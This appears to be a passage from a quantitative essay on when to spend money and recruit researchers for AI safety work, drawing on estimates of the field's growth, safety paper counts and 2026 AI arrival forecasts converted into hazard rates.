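Safety productivity must therefore grow by more than 5.5 percent a month. If it rises exponentially with AI capability, Gan calculates that it must increase by a factor of at least 3.16 during the takeoff. Better AI research assistants might make this possible. The requirement is lower if old safety knowledge protects less well against stronger models. In one case Gan tested, the ratio could rise if productivity tripled and early knowledge lost half its protective value by the end.

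The compute term also depends on an unusual assumption. In the baseline, how much the lab learns depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. A 5 percent share therefore produces as much knowledge per month at the end of the takeoff as at the start, even though it is eight times as much compute by then. If the part of learning that uses compute instead grew with the square root of total compute, the compute term would disappear from the formula, but the hazard and quality terms would still shift safety work towards the start.

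To find out whether total safety compute falls as well, we can add the growth of the lab's compute back to the formula, which cancels the compute term. With constant safety productivity, total safety compute grows at

**growth of the customers' share + 2 × discount rate − 2 × (current hazard ÷ total hazard still ahead) − growth of model quality**

Total safety compute can therefore rise while customers are quickly regaining their share, but must fall once that share stops growing. It also both rises and falls under Gan's best plan with a single change of shares. In that plan, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for the first year or so, then 5 percent, while capability research gets 50 percent throughout. The next table shows the amounts, with the lab's initial compute set at 100.

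| Time | Safety's share | Total compute | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.8% | 100 | 26 |
| Month 6 | 25.8% | 200 | 52 |
| Just before the change, in month 12 | 25.8% | 405 | 105 |
| Just after the change | 5% | 405 | 20 |
| Month 18 | 5% | 800 | 40 |

Safety compute quadruples, drops by four fifths and then doubles, ending about 55 percent above its initial level. The plan front-loads safety's share of compute but not the amount. Even so, it uses 80 percent of its safety compute before the change, compared with 44 percent under a constant share.

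The early work makes a large difference in the model. The best constant safety share that customers can fund is 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The plan in the table lowers it to 52 percent at the same cost to customers, with 5 percent less total safety compute. A plan with twelve stages lowers it to 51 percent. That plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reaches the 5 percent minimum around month 15. By then it uses less safety compute than on the first day, even though the lab's total compute has grown almost sixfold.

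Gan's model and Cook and Corlouer's alternate model lead to nearly opposite recommendations on timing, largely because they differ in how long safety work keeps its value. Knowledge never goes out of date in Gan's baseline, while direct work in the alternate model loses almost 40 percent of its value each year.

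## What shape do current growth rates and arrival forecasts imply?

Most published schedules used guesses about growth and arrival dates made in 2022 or earlier. We can now put newer figures for both into the rules for spending and recruiting.

### How fast the field has grown

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years averages 40 percent a year, but the curves McAleese fitted to the new data grow more slowly, at 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for non-technical staff.

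The rates differ because of how McAleese counted. For each organisation, McAleese guessed the number of safety staff from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then used that number for every year since the organisation was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. This makes the estimates for the early years too high. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, and McAleese agreed that the new estimate of about 50 was too high.

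The founding dates let us recount 2022 by the new method. The organisations that existed then have 386 technical and 294 non-technical staff, or 680 in total. On this count, the field grew by 17 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. That is too low, because it leaves out all hiring by organisations that already existed. The 40 percent figure is too high, because it treats organisations that McAleese missed in 2022 as new. The fitted rates of 21 to 30 percent fall between the two, so they are a reasonable working range.

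The list also leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that, many Chinese groups, and researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised past years upwards and inferred that the current technical count could be 50 to 100 percent too low. Missing the same proportion of people every year would not affect the growth rate, but if the number of uncounted people is growing faster than the listed organisations, the field is growing faster than the list suggests.

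### Safety papers

Conference papers suggest that it is. The next table covers papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
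| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew by about 150 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, several times the highest estimate of staff growth. This is partly because the conferences accepted two and a half times as many papers of all kinds. But most of the new safety papers come from people outside the organisations McAleese counted. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026.

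The classification is also broad enough to include work on interpretability and resistance to adversarial inputs, some of which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it includes only nine papers in eight years on AI control, which aims to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do. Much of that work appears in reports and blog posts instead. Papers are therefore a poor measure of how much useful safety research exists, but they do show that researchers are entering the subject without going through a safety organisation.

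### Why measured growth is not g

In the recruiting rule, g is the rate at which the field would grow if everyone mentored. Nobody has observed a field doing that. If u is the share of time that researchers now spend on mentoring, and a is the growth from people who would have come anyway, then

**measured growth = g × u + a − δ**

Suppose the field grows by 25 percent a year after losing 5 percent of its members. If researchers spend a quarter of their time mentoring and newcomers drawn in by AI's prominence add 10 percentage points to growth, g is 80 percent. If they spend half their time mentoring and those newcomers add 20 points, g is 20 percent. Both cases produce the same headcount but call for very different recruiting plans.

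The planner also needs to know what one more hour of mentoring would add, which may differ from the average. MATS heard in its interviews that senior supervisors are in short supply, which suggests that an extra hour from a good mentor is worth more than average. An extra hour spent advertising to applicants may be worth very little.

Measured growth is still the right number for an individual donor or researcher estimating how crowded the field will become, because newcomers add to the crowding regardless of how they arrived.

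Yearly grant totals don't measure r for money either. They show how fast funders spend, while r is the return on the money they have not yet spent. That return depends on a few fortunes. Of the safety papers in the table, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than 10. The calculations below use rates from 6 to 20 percent, the range of the estimates discussed earlier.

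### When forecasters expect AI

Forecasts of AI arrival made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts much earlier. Less than three months before, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4 percent. They now expect an AI company to be able to replace all its human researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

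Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also shortened his timeline. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

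Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated soon. They doubt that this will quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field, because that may require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to drop that doubt.

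Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel from April and May. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a median of 2047 for the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace and Korzekwa (2025) helped to publish. It also warns that rewording such questions substantially changes the answers. Members of these groups also disagree with each other. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies.

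| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | One system that passes several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that affordable commercial AI outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work | 80% by 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
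| Grace and Korzekwa, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's question list, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. In the Turing test, judges who are trying to expose the machine can send it text, images and audio.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. The expert panel sets a lower bar for performance than Lifland and colleagues, since AI only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals instead of the best. But the panel also requires the AI to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human, and convince most of the panel. These extra conditions could make the panel's forecast some years later, but probably not two or three decades.

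None of these events is exactly T, the date after which safety research no longer helps. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is closer to T. It might come some time after AI surpasses experts, or before then if AI systems have already taken over AI research.

Forecasters' recent record is also a reason to shorten the long forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitics, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The panel's experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. METR reported a model at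 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

### From dates to hazards

To turn a forecast into a hazard, take the chance that AI has not arrived at the start of a period and the same chance at the end:

**average hazard = ln(chance at start ÷ chance at end) ÷ years between them**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The short forecast uses the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2028. There are 1.14 years from 10 November 2026 to the end of 2027. The logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.5 is 0.693, and dividing by 1.14 gives a hazard of 61 percent a year. Because this rate applies at each moment, the chance of arrival within twelve months is 46 percent. The ends of their range give hazards of 38 and 92 percent a year.

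The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. A planner who sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that pushes arrival past 2027 would lower the 50 percent probability to 35 percent, which reduces the hazard to 38 percent.

The expert panel's dates are conditional on AI arriving by 2100. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by the 80 percent chance that it does gives a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The 20 percent chance over the first 13 years implies an average hazard of ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 13, or about 1.7 percent a year.

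The table also includes forecasts reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Around the start of 2025, half of the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the implied hazard rises over time.

| Forecast | Hazard in each period |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (midpoint) | 61% until the end of 2027 |
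| Metaculus | 16% until March 2028, 15% until November 2030, 12% until October 2036 |
| Epoch AI's forecasters | 14% until 2030, 16% until 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 1.7% until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065, 2.0% until 2100 |

Ord's forecast falls between the last two, with a hazard that peaks just below 7 percent a year in the 2030s.

### The implied shapes

Spending should rise while r is above the hazard and fall while r is below it. Recruiting should continue while g × m is above 1. To calculate m, the next table assumes that the last hazard in each of the first three forecasts continues indefinitely. For the expert panel, it counts only research done before 2100.

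| Forecast | Spending if r is 6% or 10% | Spending if r is 15% | Spending if r is 20% | Recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (midpoint) | Falls now | Falls now | Falls now | Stops now unless g is above 61% |
| Metaculus | Falls now | Almost flat until late 2030, then rises | Rises past the expected date | Stops now if g is below 12%; otherwise continues until recruits run short |
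| Epoch AI's forecasters | Falls now | Peaks in 2030, before the expected date | Rises past the expected date | Stops now if g is below 15%, and by 2030 if it is below 16%; otherwise continues until recruits run short |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Rises past the expected date | Rises past the expected date | Rises past the expected date | Continues until recruits run short if g is above 3% |

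Only one combination peaks before the expected date. A hump requires a hazard that starts below r and later passes it, and Metaculus's hazard moves in the opposite direction. A planner who favors the hump would need to check whether the hazard in their own forecast rises with each year that AI hasn't arrived.

With r at 10 percent and η at 0.5, a fund should spend so quickly under the short forecast that only 36 percent of it is left after a year. For the same values, there is no best plan under the expert panel's forecast unless something such as slower growth limits saving.

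The recruiting column is less robust for the short forecast, because Lifland and colleagues' figure covers only the time up to 2028. Suppose someone starts three years of training now. If the hazard stays at 61 percent, they can expect to do 0.27 researcher-years of work before AI arrives. If it drops to 15 percent after 2027, they can expect to do 2.5. Training that takes half a researcher-year of mentors' time therefore returns less than that in the first case and five times that amount in the second. People who agree about the hazard through 2027 can still disagree about whether to train anyone today, because they expect different hazards afterward.

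Under the Metaculus forecast, the corresponding figure for someone who started in mid-2026 is 5.1 researcher-years. This is more than the heaviest mentoring burden considered earlier, four researcher-years per trainee.

### A few points of growth, a few years of forecast

Forecasts have moved quickly enough to reverse these recommendations within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The February Metaculus forecast discussed earlier implies a hazard of about 10 percent a year. By the middle of the year, the implied hazard was about 16 percent. With η at 0.5, a fund growing by 12 percent should have planned in February to raise spending by about 5 percent a year, and a few months later to cut it by about 8 percent a year.

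We can see how the same change affects peaks and recruiting dates by assuming a hazard that rises linearly from zero. The next table shows the results when this hazard is fitted to each Metaculus median, with all times measured from the date of the forecast.

| | Median 7 years away (February 2026) | Median 4.4 years away (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrival (M) | 7.5 years | 4.7 years |
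| Spending peaks, r = 10% | After 3.5 years | After 1.4 years |
| Spending peaks, r = 20% | After 7.1 years | After 2.8 years |
| Recruiting stops, g = 21% | After 3.8 years | At once |
| Recruiting stops, g = 25% | After 5.7 years | After 0.8 years |
| Recruiting stops, g = 30% | After 7.8 years | After 1.8 years |

McAleese fits two growth rates, 21 and 30 percent. If g equaled the measured growth rate, switching from one fitted rate to the other would change whether recruiting should end immediately or continue into 2028. Moving the median arrival forecast by less than three years changes the end date even more.

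The straight line poorly matches Metaculus forecasters' beliefs. With the mid-2026 median, it gives AI a 25 percent chance of arriving within 2.8 years and a 75 percent chance within 6.2 years, while the forecasters' figures are 1.8 and 10.3 years. Because they see both a higher risk of early arrival and a greater chance of a long wait, a fund earning 10 percent should reduce its spending over time from the start instead of building up to a peak in late 2027. A funder therefore can't determine from the median alone whether next year's budget should be larger or smaller.

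### Planning with two forecasts at once

A planner may find both the short forecast and the expert panel credible. If the planner gives them equal weight and assumes that the short forecast's 61 percent hazard continues after 2027, the combined hazard starts at 31 percent a year. Each year without AI is evidence against the short forecast, so the combined hazard falls to 16 percent after two years and 10 percent after three. A fund that earns 10 percent should therefore cut spending for about three years and then start to increase it. AI has a 45 percent chance of arriving before that increase starts.

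Under the same mixture, recruiting looks worthwhile from the start. A new trainee can expect to do 4.5 researcher-years of work, even if we count only the first ten years after a three-year training period. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the panel is right. The mixture therefore supports spending money now in case AI is close, since that produces research at once, and also training people in case AI is far away, since they would then have time to use their training. But the 4.5 figure counts all research equally, so a planner who thinks the first results matter most should put more people on research now.

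The choice of forecast matters less for a small donor, because crowding makes later contributions less valuable under every forecast. If the field keeps growing by 25 percent a year and η is 0.5, a delayed contribution loses half its value in 11 months under the short forecast, 2.4 years under the Metaculus forecast and 4.9 years under the expert panel's. Even under the panel's forecast, giving now is better unless the money would otherwise grow by more than about 14 percent a year.
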